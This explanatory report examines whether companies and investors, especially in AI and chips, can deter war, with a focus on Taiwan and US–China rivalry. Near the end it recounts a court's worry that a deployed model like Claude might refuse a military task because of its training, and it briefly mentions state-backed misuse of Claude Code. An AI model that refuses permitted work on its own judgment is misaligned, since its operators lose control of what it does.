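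### Bankers and the nineteenth-century peace

The best-known claim that financiers kept the peace is in Polanyi's *The Great Transformation* (1944). Leaving aside the Crimean War, he counted only eighteen months of war among the European great powers between 1815 and 1914. He gave part of the credit to what he called *haute finance*, international bankers such as the Rothschilds who lent to governments across Europe but were independent of any single one.

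In Polanyi's account, these bankers had made their fortunes by financing wars and did not object to small ones, but a general war between the great powers would have upset the currencies and bonds on which their business relied. They had some influence over whether one broke out because governments needed to borrow, and a government that behaved recklessly would find it harder to renew its loans.

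This peace was more limited than Kant's, since Europeans fought colonial wars throughout the period, often with borrowed money. It is hard to separate the bankers' influence from that of diplomacy, and Polanyi gave a large role to the balance of power, in which weaker states join against any state that threatens to dominate. Still, his account identifies a kind of influence that lobbying lacks, because the Rothschilds had something that a finance minister needed and could not easily get elsewhere. As governments collected more tax and sold more bonds directly to the public, they needed any one banking house less.

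### Why finance failed in 1914

Financiers had good reasons to oppose a European war in 1914, and some told political leaders so. In June the Hamburg banker Max Warburg met Kaiser Wilhelm II, who was worried about Russian rearmament and wondered whether to attack rather than wait. By his later account, Warburg advised against attacking because Germany was growing stronger with every year of peace. As war approached, the governor of the Bank of England told David Lloyd George, the chancellor of the exchequer, that the City opposed British intervention. Lord Rothschild asked *The Times* to moderate its leading articles, but the newspaper treated the request as foreign financial pressure and refused.

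These men had a stake in peace, wanted it and could reach the people in power, but they could not change the state's decision. They also had very little time. Ferguson has found that bond prices hardly reflected the danger until late July 1914, so governments had almost no warning from markets before the armies began to mobilise.

Tooze thinks the First World War is too large an exception for supporters of the capitalist peace to set aside, even though they argue only that capitalism makes war less likely. The war accounts for 27 per cent of all battlefield deaths between 1816 and 1997, and it followed a burst of globalisation as significant as anything since 1970.

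One explanation, in line with Schumpeter's, is that commerce was still too weak to overcome the old elites. That would account for why a banker's advice counted for so little in Berlin. Polanyi instead thought that a modern institution, the market economy, had itself produced the nationalism and economic rivalry that destroyed the peace.

Gartzke and Yonatan Lupu argue that commerce did not prevent the First World War because the July crisis started with Austria-Hungary, Serbia and Russia, which had weaker economic ties than Britain, France and Germany did. Alliances then pulled the others in. This is a persuasive account of how the war started, but Britain and Germany were major trading partners, and their trade did not stop them from fighting each other once their allies were at war.

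Tooze argues that globalisation helped cause the First World War. Countries were industrialising at different speeds and watching one another do it, so each could see itself as defending its place in history against a rising rival. Foreign investment made this worse in at least one case. French savers bought Russian bonds that helped pay for railways, and German generals feared those railways would soon let Russia mobilise too fast for Germany's war plan to work.

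This best explains Warburg's failure. He told the Kaiser that waiting favored Germany, while the generals believed it favored Russia. French investors had put money into peaceful commerce, among other things, and had helped create a reason for preventive war.

### Companies that tried to prevent a war

Business historians have written far more about companies that profited from war than about companies that tried to stop one. Companies' clearest successes at preventing war came in disputes where neither government had much to gain. In December 1895 President Grover Cleveland threatened Britain over the border between Venezuela and British Guiana. Share prices in New York fell sharply within days, and many bankers and merchants protested. The two governments eventually agreed to arbitration. Business probably helped, but Britain was also distracted by a quarrel with Germany over South Africa,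 and few people in London thought the disputed land was worth a war.

Three years later American business had less success. Many business leaders opposed a war with Spain over Cuba during the winter of 1897–98. After the battleship *Maine* exploded in Havana harbour, public anger and pressure from Congress grew, and President William McKinley asked for war in April. By then some business leaders had come to prefer a short war to months of uncertainty, which shows that companies can dislike war and still accept it as a way to end a crisis.

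Companies have a better record of repairing commerce after a dispute between states. *Trade Wars, International Supply Chains, and Business Associations* describes how companies and business associations helped restore supply chains disrupted by a trade war between Norway and Portugal from 1921 to 1923. But that dispute was about trade, which the companies understood as well as any minister did, and they did not have to persuade military leaders.

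Russia's invasion of Ukraine is the most important recent test. The country's richest businessmen had property, customers and bank accounts in the West, and sanctions cost them a great deal. *Business Elites and State-Business Relations* (Yakovlev, Marandici and colleagues, 2025) reports that most Russian businessmen nevertheless adapted quickly to the war, while the 15 richest became "reluctant accomplices". It also describes growing state control of the economy and a redistribution of property. *Russia's elites pay ever greater price for Ukraine war* (Kovaleva, 2026) reports that by September 2026 President Putin was making big business bear the costs of the invasion and stamping out dissent among the elite, although concern was growing.

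The Russian case shows that businessmen who lose money because of a war don't gain influence over it when the state controls whether they keep their companies. War can even strengthen that control, because a government that needs money has a reason to take it from the people who might object.

### Which companies, which states and what access

A company is most likely to oppose a war if it already earns a lot in the country its government might fight, or relies on that country for supplies. An arms manufacturer has no such reason, and a company that a foreign government has shut out may even hope that force will open the market. Executives' politics matter too. Surveys of American business leaders during the Vietnam War suggest that their opinions reflected their views on domestic issues as well as their interest in trade.

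The best evidence that such companies restrain governments comes from pairs of states in which both governments depend on business, which may not describe the United States and China. Wig and colleagues give party elites as their example of a support group in China today. If Chinese companies have no comparable hold on their government, the United States and China are the kind of pair for which the table links business backing to more disputes. That link was strongest between major powers.

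Warburg could speak to the Kaiser and Russian tycoons knew Putin, but Germany and Russia still went to war, so personal access is not enough. A company also needs something that the leader cannot replace or confiscate before deciding whether to fight. Nineteenth-century bankers had this while governments depended on their loans.

Even then, the leader may want something that can't be measured in money. E-International Relations' *Why Nations Fight* (2012) summarises a study of the motives behind 94 wars since 1648 that involved great powers or states aspiring to become one. Material interests motivated only 8 of them, and security 19. Standing, meaning the wish for honour and recognition, was a primary or secondary motive in 62. Assigning motives to long-dead leaders takes a lot of judgement, and a list of wars can't include any that investors prevented. But if these figures are even roughly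 right, they support the view of Gartzke and colleagues that commercial losses prevent minor disputes more easily than major wars.

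## What AI companies and investors would lose and gain from conflict

Most American AI companies earn little in China, but they depend on chips made in Taiwan, which China claims. Eyck Freymann of the Hoover Institution said in an interview that Taiwan makes 99 per cent of the Nvidia processors used to train the next generation of AI models (carried by UALR Public Radio, 2026). Bloomberg Economics estimates that Taiwan has 62 per cent of the world's capacity for the most advanced logic chips (reprinted in Insurance Journal, 2026), but that figure includes chips for phones and computers, some of which Samsung and Intel make. Developers of frontier AI have fewer alternatives, so Freymann's figure describes their position better.

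New American factories won't end this dependence soon. Jacobs reports that projects under way should raise the US share of global chip output to only about 10 per cent by 2030. Even American-made chips have to go to Taiwan for packaging, the delicate final stage of production, according to The Straits Times. They also cost over 25 per cent more, according to industry executives cited in Newsmax's *Bessent Warns of 'Economic Apocalypse' if Taiwan Lost* (2026).

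### The cost of a war over Taiwan

Bloomberg Economics modelled several ways a dispute over Taiwan could develop. The table shows the estimated percentage change in economic output in the first year.

| Scenario | World | China | United States | Taiwan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| War between the US and China | −9.6 | −11 | −6.6 | −40 |
| Year-long blockade of Taiwan | −5.3 | −8.9 | −3.2 | −12.5 |
| Higher tension without a major crisis | −0.2 | −0.6 | −0.2 | – |

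The estimates combine chip shortages, lost trade and turmoil in financial markets. Bloomberg assumes that factories cut their output in step with the supply of chips, because one missing component can stop a whole production line. In its war scenario, the United States and China stop trading with each other, and fighting disrupts ports across East Asia. Expected volatility in share prices jumps about as much as it did after Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022. Bloomberg warns that the real financial shock could be larger because American markets depend heavily on optimism about AI. The estimates may therefore leave out much of what AI investors would lose. TSMC's ten largest customers have a combined market value of $14 trillion, so a 10 per cent fall would cost their shareholders $1.4 trillion.

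A confidential 2022 study for the Semiconductor Industry Association forecast larger losses. According to Newsmax, it found that losing Taiwan's chips would cut output by 11 per cent in the United States and 16 per cent in China. Both forecasts depend on strong assumptions, but in both, China would lose more than the United States.

Higher tension (the last row of the table) would cost the United States about a sixteenth as much as a blockade, and Bloomberg considers it the most likely of its scenarios. A company could therefore lobby hard against a blockade but care little about years of tariffs and hostile speeches.

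### Data centres and debt

Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta spent more than $210 billion on capital projects in the third quarter of 2026, 84 per cent more than a year earlier, according to *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald 2026). They expect to spend $720 billion to $740 billion over the whole year. Much of this money buys chips, and Bloomberg estimates that a blockade of Taiwan would exhaust the world's chip inventories within weeks. The companies would then earn nothing from data centres still waiting for processors.

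The companies would still owe interest on the money they had borrowed to build it. Amazon, Alphabet, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle issued $218 billion of investment-grade bonds in the first nine months of 2026, according to LaC News24's *Big tech, utili record ma Wall Street trema*. Bank of America expects the hyperscalers' capital spending to reach as much as $1.16 trillion in 2027, about $163 billion more than their businesses would bring in.

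Lenders and shareholders see the risk of conflict differently. A Meta bondholder gets a fixed payment however well the company does, so it gains little if Meta beats a Chinese competitor but loses heavily if Meta can't pay. Shareholders keep any extra profit, so they may accept more risk to get it.

A company that already owns many processors might also lose less than its rivals. If Taiwan stopped shipping chips, those already in American data centres would become scarce, and their owners could charge more for their use. This would help Microsoft more than a young developer that rents computing power. But it is a poor reason for Microsoft to want a war, because investors value it and the other hyperscalers for growth that would need new chips.

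### Foreign customers and owners

Nvidia had more to lose in China than most American AI companies. China accounted for about 13 per cent of its revenue in the fiscal year that ended in January 2025. In October 2025, Jensen Huang said that export controls had cut Nvidia's share of China's market for AI chips from 95 per cent to zero. Meta's social networks are unavailable in China, but Chinese exporters advertise on them to reach customers elsewhere, and China accounted for about 11 per cent of Meta's revenue in 2024. OpenAI and Anthropic don't offer their services in China, so they would lose hardly any customers there if relations broke down.

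A small group of companies and funds owns much of the leading AI developers. After OpenAI restructured in October 2025, Microsoft held about 27 per cent of it and OpenAI's non-profit foundation about 26 per cent. Amazon and Google have large stakes in Anthropic and sell it computing power. Google, which develops the Gemini models, belongs to Alphabet, a listed company. Elon Musk's AI developer, xAI, merged with his rocket company, SpaceX, in February 2026.

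Several investors own parts of rival laboratories. Microsoft, Amazon and Nvidia have each invested in both OpenAI and Anthropic. MGX, an investment company backed by Abu Dhabi, has bought into OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, and Qatar's sovereign wealth fund has invested in Anthropic and xAI. Owning parts of three laboratories makes it less important to MGX which of them wins, but gives it little protection against a war in Taiwan, because all three need chips from there.

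Chinese developers have mostly Chinese owners. DeepSeek belongs mainly to its founder, Liang Wenfeng, and his hedge fund, while Alibaba and Tencent pay for their own models and hold stakes in younger companies. Since January 2025, US Treasury rules have barred Americans from many private investments in Chinese AI. The original rules exempted publicly traded shares, so American funds could still own part of Alibaba, but they can sell those shares quickly in a crisis. China restricts investment too, and in April 2026 it blocked Meta's $2 billion purchase of Manus, an AI company with Chinese founders, as The Business Times' *Why national security* notes.

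Gulf investors are among the few who can still invest in private AI companies in both the United States and China. Prosperity7, a venture fund owned by Saudi Aramco, invested in the Chinese developer Zhipu as well as in American technology. Proposals to widen foreign ownership would start from a very low level.

### Does chip dependence protect Taiwan?

The term "silicon shield" became popular through Craig Addison's 2001 book of that name, according to Casimir Pulaski Foundation's *180 kilometers that shape the global economy*. ISDP's *The Silicon Shield Erosion* distinguishes two parts of the theory. China may hold back from invading because it needs Taiwan's chips, and the United States is more likely to defend the island because it needs them too.

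China has a great deal to lose. It relies on Taiwan for up to 60 per cent of its chip imports, according to the Australian Institute of International Affairs' *Has the Shield Become a Snare?*. Its dependence on shipping may matter even more. IANS's *China to face huge economic costs if Taiwan Strait is blocked* (2026) cites research by the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, showing that nearly $1.3 trillion of Chinese trade crossed the strait in 2024, including 58 per cent of China's imports by sea. Building more chip factories at home would not reduce this dependence.

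China couldn't produce advanced chips for long if it seized TSMC's factories and their foreign suppliers withdrew. TSMC needs Japanese chemicals, American design software, and extreme ultraviolet lithography machines, which print the smallest patterns on chips and which only the Dutch company ASML makes. Some people argue that the factories make an invasion more attractive, because China could seize them and solve its chip problem at once. Pham and Scholten (2026), in *The Chain of Peace*, accept that this would be true if TSMC could work with Taiwanese supplies alone.

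Pham and Scholten therefore compare the supply chain to a testudo, the Roman formation in which soldiers locked their shields together. Their study, *Complex global value chains and economic interdependence* (2026), examined whether international crises escalated, using qualitative comparative analysis, a method that finds which combinations of conditions tend to occur with an outcome. They conclude that trade in goods with complex international supply chains is a much stronger deterrent than other trade. We can't infer from a pattern across crises how much weight Xi Jinping gives to ASML.

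The argument also covers only one motive for an attack. China might accept the destruction of TSMC if this hurt American AI more than its own. Export controls make that more likely, because they already keep China from getting many of the best AI chips TSMC makes.

Beijing may also care too little about chips for them to determine whether it attacks Taiwan. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Will China's Reliance on Taiwanese Chips Prevent a War?* accepts that Taiwan's factories give China more to lose by using force, but concludes that China would almost certainly attack if Taiwan formally declared independence. Exame's *Taiwan além dos chips* (2026) points to China's zero-Covid policy, which the government continued through two years of damage to growth. Xi treats unification as part of a national mission, and his government may tolerate an enormous loss to achieve it.

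But Chinese leaders do appear to weigh some of the risks. Chatham House's *A Taiwan crisis would cause far more global economic damage* (2026) says that they "are not geopolitical gamblers" and that they care about their reputation, particularly in developing countries. Bloomberg thinks they probably still see an all-out attack as too risky, partly because it could fail. The shield probably gives them one more reason to wait as long as they think unification remains possible. It would deter them much less if they came to believe that waiting meant losing Taiwan for good.

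The American half of the theory is a problem for anyone who hopes business will keep the peace, because it works by making the United States more willing to fight. Goldstein (2026), in *Don't let Taiwan's silicon shield become a US silicon trap*, worries that TSMC's plan to spend $250 billion on ten plants in the United States may come to look like a large bribe for American protection. Pham and Scholten instead expect that Washington would be less willing to defend Taiwan once it could make enough chips at home.

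Goldstein's worry fits the next few years better, because the new plants will still depend on Taiwan. Pham and Scholten's worry would become more serious if the United States built the rest of the supply chain. The Trump administration wants domestic factories to meet 40 per cent of American demand for advanced chips by the end of the president's term, according to the Stimson Center's *All-In on AI*. Taiwan has said that moving 40 per cent of its chip capacity would be impossible.

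### When states use suppliers as weapons

The political scientists Henry Farrell and Abraham Newman described "weaponised interdependence" in 2019. Many international networks run through a few central companies that others can't easily avoid. A state with legal power over one of these companies can use it to watch what others do or to cut them off. The state can then coerce others through a network that the companies may have built only to make money. *Beyond the Silicon Shield* (2026) applies the idea to chips and notes that it challenges the older belief that dense economic ties create stability by themselves.

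Chinese chip factories have no other supplier for the most advanced machines made by ASML, a Dutch company. The United States pressed the Dutch government to restrict exports, and Japan introduced parallel restrictions on its equipment makers. These controls let Washington limit what Chinese factories produced without owning ASML or the factories. China has similar power over rare earths, metals that manufacturers need for magnets and electronics. In October 2025 it announced broad export controls on them, then suspended many of the new rules within weeks as part of a deal with Trump.

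This kind of coercion becomes less effective with use because the victim looks for other suppliers. Pham and Scholten think American controls have given China a strong reason to replace foreign technology. Doing so would leave China with less to lose from a war over Taiwan, in line with Dale Copeland's argument about expected trade.

China is still far from making all the chips it needs, so the shared stake remains, though it is shrinking. When the Council on Foreign Relations examined the question in about 2023, China reportedly made only around 16 per cent of the chips it needed, against a target of 70 per cent by 2025. Pham and Scholten cite assessments that China won't have its own working extreme ultraviolet machine before 2030.

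American policy has also been inconsistent. The Trump administration lifted restrictions on chip-design software in July 2025. In January 2026 it agreed to consider sales of Nvidia's H200 processors case by case, and it later cleared sales to about ten Chinese companies, including Tencent and ByteDance. Pham and Scholten argue that such reversals give China an incentive to become self-sufficient without reliably denying it the chips. They prefer narrow controls on military technology, with clear conditions for removing them.

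Their advice depends on when a war is most likely, and they acknowledge that someone who expects one within a few years might reasonably put the technological lead first. Companies would also diversify without coercion, since depending on one island is a commercial risk. Ketagalan Media's *From King Cotton to Managed Diffusion* (2026) calls this Taiwan's paradox, because customers try harder to reduce their reliance on the island as it becomes more indispensable.

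### Pax Silica

The United States is trying to build interdependence among its partners instead. It leads Pax Silica, a coalition organised by the State Department official Jacob Helberg to secure the supply chains AI depends on. By June 2026, fifteen countries had signed the coalition's declaration, and Taiwan had endorsed its principles through a separate arrangement. Gulf members contribute energy and money, and others contribute minerals, machinery or engineers.

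Ryan Fedasiuk, a former State Department adviser, makes the case for the coalition in Jerusalem Strategic Tribune's *A Peace Etched in Silicon* (2026). He thinks AI will bind countries together more firmly than ordinary trade because they are contributing to one enormous project and switching suppliers will be costly for decades. His best example is Israel and Qatar, which joined within 48 hours of each other in January 2026 although they have no formal diplomatic relations. But each signed an American declaration rather than an agreement with the other, and Israel had bombed Qatar's capital only four months earlier.

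China isn't a member of the coalition, so even if Fedasiuk is right about the members, the coalition might only prevent disputes between countries that were unlikely to fight a major war anyway. It might also leave the United States and China, the most dangerous pair, with fewer shared interests. The coalition could still deter China if it let Chinese companies buy its members' products, because China would then have supplies to lose. Refusing to sell would protect the members' supply chains but remove this deterrent. Fedasiuk also warns that the project could fail if its factories are never built or if Washington treats partners as vassals.

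### What companies gain from rivalry

Defence work has so far brought frontier developers little of their income. In July 2025 the Pentagon gave OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI contracts worth up to $200 million each. By February 2026 Anthropic's revenue was running at about $14 billion a year, so the full $200 million, paid in a single year, would have been less than 1.5 per cent of its revenue. The big cloud companies depend on the military even less. Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Oracle share a Pentagon cloud contract worth up to $9 billion, while the four largest spenders on data centres together now spend that much on capital projects about every four days.

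Companies that build military software on top of these models, by contrast, can get more orders when tension between states rises. Palantir, which sells data analysis to governments and businesses, got about 55 per cent of its revenue from government customers in 2024, although much of its government work has nothing to do with China.

Chipmakers gain more from subsidies. The CHIPS and Science Act of 2022 provided $52.7 billion for American chip manufacturing, research and training, largely to reduce reliance on Asia. Jacobs describes how the Trump administration has since used tariffs, government shareholdings and direct demands on executives to bring production home. Intel, whose largest factories are in the United States, benefits from this policy more than Nvidia, which would pay more to have its chips made there.

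For developers, the most valuable gain may be lighter regulation. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (Abiri, 2025) describes how companies and politicians cite the race with China to argue against safety rules. In its 2025 advice to the White House on AI policy, OpenAI warned of a Chinese Communist Party "determined to overtake us by 2030". Supporters of a ten-year ban on state AI laws used similar arguments that year. The House of Representatives passed the ban, but it never became law. Abiri thinks giving up safety rules is pointless even as a way to win the race, because the performance gap between American and Chinese systems shrank from 9 to 2 per cent in thirteen months.

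Talk of a race with China can also help a company build data centres. The investor Kevin O'Leary wants to build a 9-gigawatt data centre in Box Elder County, Utah, where many residents oppose it. He told CNN viewers that if they wanted China to lead, they should "just stop building data centers". Common Dreams' *The 'AI Race' Against China Is a Dangerous, Dishonest Narrative* quotes him as evidence that executives and officials use the Chinese threat to sell an unpopular industry. It also cites a Gallup poll in which 71 per cent of Americans opposed data centres in their area.

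O'Leary has an interest in what he says. But the evidence doesn't support Common Dreams's further claim that the Chinese threat is "nothing more than a performative manipulation". Anthropic says a Chinese state-sponsored group misused Claude Code in 2025, and this was a real security problem even if Anthropic gained from publicising it.

A company might accept rivalry between states even though war would badly damage it. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that a war would destroy 60 per cent of a developer's value and that lasting rivalry raises the chance of war by one percentage point a year. The added risk costs the developer an expected 0.6 per cent of its value each year. If weaker regulation and protection from Chinese competitors are worth more than that, its shareholders gain from the rivalry. This calculation leaves out the harm to everyone else who would suffer in the war, as a company's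 own calculation might.

### Anthropic and Nvidia on chips for China

Anthropic wants the United States to keep advanced chips from China. According to a column in Mint, it published a paper arguing for this in May 2026, while Trump was visiting Beijing. The paper also called for action against distillation, which means training a model on the answers of another developer's model. Anthropic regards this as the theft of research that cost American companies billions of dollars.

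Its security argument is that China has talented engineers but too few chips. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, argued in a January 2025 essay that an authoritarian government with the strongest AI could gain a military lead and perhaps keep it. Chip controls would make this less likely and give democracies more time. The Mint columnist sees a business motive too. Chinese developers give away capable models, which makes it harder for Anthropic and its competitors to recover their investments. Controls could also leave more of the scarce supply of chips for American buyers.

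Nvidia has lobbied hard to be allowed to sell its chips to China. Huang argues that if Chinese developers can't buy American chips, they will buy from Huawei and build their software around its products, and those products could then spread to other countries. This is a serious argument about security and influence, but Nvidia also has a large financial interest in selling to China, a market Huang has estimated could be worth $50 billion a year.

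The best evidence of sincerity is what a company does when its view costs it money. In 2025 Anthropic stopped serving companies with majority Chinese ownership anywhere in the world, and Amodei later said it had given up several hundred million dollars in revenue by cutting off firms linked to the Chinese Communist Party. It also supported a California safety law, which doesn't fit the theory that talk of China is only a way to avoid regulation. Nvidia hasn't faced this kind of test, because the policy it recommends would increase its sales. Anthropic may be sincere and still wrong about how the controls will affect the risk of war.

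### Who would prefer calm

The table gives a judgement for each main kind of stakeholder. "Calm" means fewer restrictions and threats between the United States and China as well as no war.

| Stakeholder | Main loss from a war | Gain from lasting rivalry | Likely preference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | Its supply of processors | Little; it loses Chinese sales | Calm |
| TSMC | Its most advanced factories | Subsidies for plants abroad | Calm |
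| Hyperscalers | New chips and expected growth | Public contracts and political support for data centres | No war, but rivalry is tolerable |
| OpenAI and Anthropic | Computing power and new funding | Protection from Chinese competitors | Rivalry short of war |
| Lenders | Repayment of their loans | Very little | Calm |
| Investors in several laboratories | Most of their AI holdings at once | Mixed, if they also own chipmakers | Calm, but less strongly than lenders |
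| Gulf funds | AI holdings, and data centres if war reaches their region | American chips in return for loyalty | Calm, with access to both sides |
| Military software companies | Some suppliers and civilian customers | More orders | Rivalry short of war |

Almost none of these stakeholders would choose a war over Taiwan, but those that want calm may want it only because it serves their interests. Nvidia would be happy with tense relations as long as it could still sell chips. OpenAI and Anthropic might come to prefer calm if rivalry threatened their chip supply from Taiwan, or if governments used it as a reason to take control of their models.

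Chinese companies have similar disagreements. Tencent and ByteDance would gain from better relations because they could buy more Nvidia processors. Huawei sells the domestic alternative, so American export controls bring it customers. Bloomberg expects Huawei's self-sufficient supply chain to give its phone business some protection even in a war, when Apple would lose more than 90 per cent of its iPhone sales.

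## How much influence AI companies and investors have over governments

Most people with money in frontier AI would rather avoid a war over Taiwan, but governments decide whether to fight one. Companies and investors can influence that decision only by persuading officials or creating a problem that officials notice. In *Silicon Sovereigns*, Chesterman (2025) argues that AI is moving economic and, increasingly, political power from governments to companies. His evidence is mostly about research and regulation. For example, industry released nearly all the significant machine-learning models of 2022, and many governments have hesitated to regulate AI for fear of driving innovation elsewhere. He also compares technology companies with the East India Company, which he acknowledges had its own army. A government that is slow to regulate OpenAI may still ignore the company's views on whether to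 go to war.

### Lobbying and personal access

A company executive with access to a president can offer information, political support and domestic investment. The president usually loses little by refusing, so lobbying works best when the president already has some reason to agree.

Nvidia's campaign to sell AI chips in China is the most successful recent example of an AI company influencing a government. The United States restricted such sales in 2022 and later tightened the rules. In April 2025 the Trump administration stopped sales of the H20, a weaker chip that Nvidia had designed for China, but it allowed them again in July after Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, met Trump. Huang then lobbied for permission to sell the H200, a much more powerful chip, and Trump agreed to allow it in December 2025, after a summit with Xi Jinping.

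Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* lists the conditions Washington set in return for approving the shipments. Nvidia could send China no more than half the quantity it shipped to American customers for domestic use, a third party had to test the chips in the United States, and the government charged a 25 per cent tariff on chips that passed through the country.

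*US licenses widen Nvidia H200 access in China, but shipments remain minimal* (Li, 2026) reports that more Chinese companies had licences to buy the H200 by July 2026, but that deliveries were still negligible. Sales of the H200 and related chips then reached $2.4 billion in the quarter that ended on 25 October. AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026) reports that several large Chinese internet companies had each obtained about 10,000 H200s, while around 600,000 remained in Hong Kong because Beijing withheld approval for large-scale imports. In November Nvidia said it had stopped shipping H200s but did not say why. Even at $2.4 billion a quarter, its sales would have been less than a fifth of the $50 billion a year that Huang thought China could be worth.

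Huang had persuaded the American president, but Chinese officials decided how many chips entered China. He also had only partial success in Washington, where the administration never agreed to sales of Nvidia's more advanced Blackwell chips, according to The Straits Times' *Nvidia stops selling AI chips to China despite US approval*. On 16 November 2026, days after Huang resigned, the Commerce Department issued a rule to stop Chinese companies from using American chips remotely through data centres abroad. His absence may have made this easier, though officials had probably begun drafting the rule before he left.

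A president can grant an export licence and withdraw it later, and Trump could present this one as good for American business. An executive who asked him to keep the navy out of the Taiwan Strait would be making a much bigger request, and admirals know the subject better than she does.

AI companies also spend money on elections, partly against each other. Leading the Future, a political group that opposes strict AI regulation, launched in August 2025 with more than $100 million from backers including Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. In February 2026 Anthropic gave $20 million to a group that supports regulation. The two sides disagree about how to regulate AI, so the money probably buys little influence over decisions about war.

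### Falling markets and borrowing costs

Investors can put pressure on a government without speaking to anyone in it. Selling shares shrinks voters' pensions, and selling government bonds makes the treasury pay more to borrow.

Trump has backed down several times after markets fell. The table lists three cases in which he had threatened other countries, and other possible reasons he backed down. The S&P 500 is an index of large American companies.

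| Dispute | Fall in the S&P 500 | What Trump did next | Other possible reasons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worldwide tariffs, April 2025 | About 12% in four days | Paused most of the higher tariffs for 90 days | Other governments had offered to negotiate |
| Tariff threat against China, October 2025 | 2.7% in one day | Softened his tone within two days and made a deal within three weeks | China could withhold rare earths |
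| Tariff threat over Greenland, January 2026 | About 2% in one day | Ruled out force and dropped the tariffs the next day | Europe might retaliate, and NATO's leader had offered talks |

The evidence that markets caused Trump to retreat on tariffs is strongest for April 2025. The interest rate on ten-year US government bonds rose from about 4 to about 4.5 per cent in less than a week. After easing tariffs on most countries, Trump said that he had been watching the bond market and that people were getting "a little queasy". But on the same day he raised the tariff on Chinese goods to 125 per cent, which worsened the dispute with America's main rival.

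The threat to rare earth supplies could explain the October 2025 retreat even without pressure from investors. The Greenland case is harder to judge because, within a few days, markets fell and European governments and some members of Congress objected. It is the only one of the three cases that involved a possible use of force, although an attack on a NATO ally was unlikely anyway. A list of retreats also leaves out the times when the president carried on despite falling markets. In November 2026, for example, technology shares fell steeply, but the administration still introduced new export restrictions.

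AI investors have less influence over governments through bonds than through shares. A crash in AI shares would raise borrowing costs for Oracle or Meta, but frightened investors often move their money into US government bonds, which lowers the government's borrowing costs. April 2025 was unusual because shares and government bonds fell together.

Investors' expectations can weaken market pressure further. By May 2025 traders were using the acronym TACO, for "Trump always chickens out". If investors expect him to back down, they have less reason to sell when he makes a threat, and the calm market then gives him less reason to back down. This is manageable with tariffs, because he can cancel them once the market falls, but he can't undo a missile strike.

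### Anthropic's refusal

A company can also refuse to sell a government a service it wants. The pressure this creates depends on how much harm each month without the service would cause and how many months the government would need to find a replacement.

American intelligence and defence agencies have used Claude since 2024. In autumn 2025 the Pentagon asked Anthropic to permit "all lawful uses" of Claude. According to the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), Anthropic agreed to drop most of its restrictions but kept those on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans.

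Amodei (2026), in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*, gave as his reasons that frontier AI was not yet reliable enough to select and attack targets without human involvement, and that surveillance law had not caught up with AI. For example, the government can already buy records of Americans' movements and web browsing without a warrant, and AI could combine them into a detailed picture of anyone's life.

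The Pentagon didn't want a supplier to make these choices. On 24 February 2026 Pete Hegseth, the secretary of war, told Anthropic that the department had other suppliers who "would never hold any veto power" over it. He gave the company three days to agree to supply Claude without the restrictions. If it refused, he would either exclude it as a risk to the military's supply chain or use the Defense Production Act to force it to comply. Amodei refused. On 27 February Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth told defence contractors to stop doing business with the company.

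Other developers were ready to take the work. That night OpenAI announced an agreement to supply the Pentagon's classified networks. It said its contract contained similar limits, but it accepted the "all lawful" standard that Anthropic had rejected. By June, as the Pentagon had announced, most of its AI work was with suppliers other than Anthropic.

Anthropic had also made itself easy to replace. Amodei offered to help with the handover and to keep supplying Claude in the meantime, and Trump allowed six months for the transition. This protected soldiers who relied on Claude, but it meant Anthropic's refusal put almost no pressure on military operations.

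Anthropic's allies mostly helped it in court. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* lists supporting briefs from employees of OpenAI and Google, technology trade associations, and socially minded investors such as Omidyar Network. Microsoft, which had invested in Anthropic and also supplies the military, supported the company in the California case. But none of the large cloud companies stopped serving the Pentagon.

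Anthropic sued in two courts because Hegseth had used two laws against it. On 27 August Judge Rita Lin in California ruled for Anthropic, finding that the government had unlawfully punished it for its criticism. On 25 September a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other ban by two votes to one. Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA* explains that the law in the California case concerns sabotage by an "adversary", while the one in the Washington case covers risks from "any person". In Washington, the Pentagon therefore didn't have to show that Anthropic meant any harm.

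The Washington court also accepted that Claude's training could create a risk by itself. The Pentagon had conceded that Anthropic could not access Claude once the military had installed it, so the company could not switch it off during an operation. But the court was concerned that Claude might refuse a task because of how Anthropic had trained it. A developer may therefore influence a military operation without knowing about it.

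The dispute is still in court. In October, Anthropic asked all the court's judges to rehear the case, and the government opposed this in November. Morse's *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* (2026) argues that a rehearing is likely because the court has reversed rulings that favoured the government in three major cases since 2018. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) points out that, for now, the government's single victory is enough to create legal risks for contractors that rely on Claude.

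Anthropic was trying to limit how the United States used AI in war, not to influence whether it went to war. Amodei wrote that the Pentagon makes military decisions and that Anthropic had never objected to a particular operation. But the appeals court also described a dispute over whether the contract barred Claude's use in an overseas operation that was already under way, as Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic*. If Anthropic did object to that use, it came closer to restraining the military than Amodei's statement suggests.

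The company still has some bargaining power, because a government finds it harder to punish a developer when no rival has a model as good. Officials kept discussing how to use the company's Mythos model while they fought the company in court.

### Withdrawing a service during a war

A supplier can have a faster effect if a military depends on it during an operation. In September 2022 Ukraine sent explosive naval drones towards the Russian fleet at Sevastopol in Crimea. The drones relied on the satellite internet service Starlink, run by Elon Musk's company SpaceX, but Starlink was not active near the Crimean coast. Ukrainian officials asked Musk to switch it on there. He refused because he feared the attack could lead to a nuclear response, and the drones lost their connection and failed. Musk's biographer, Walter Isaacson, first wrote that Musk had ordered existing coverage to be switched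 off, but later corrected this.

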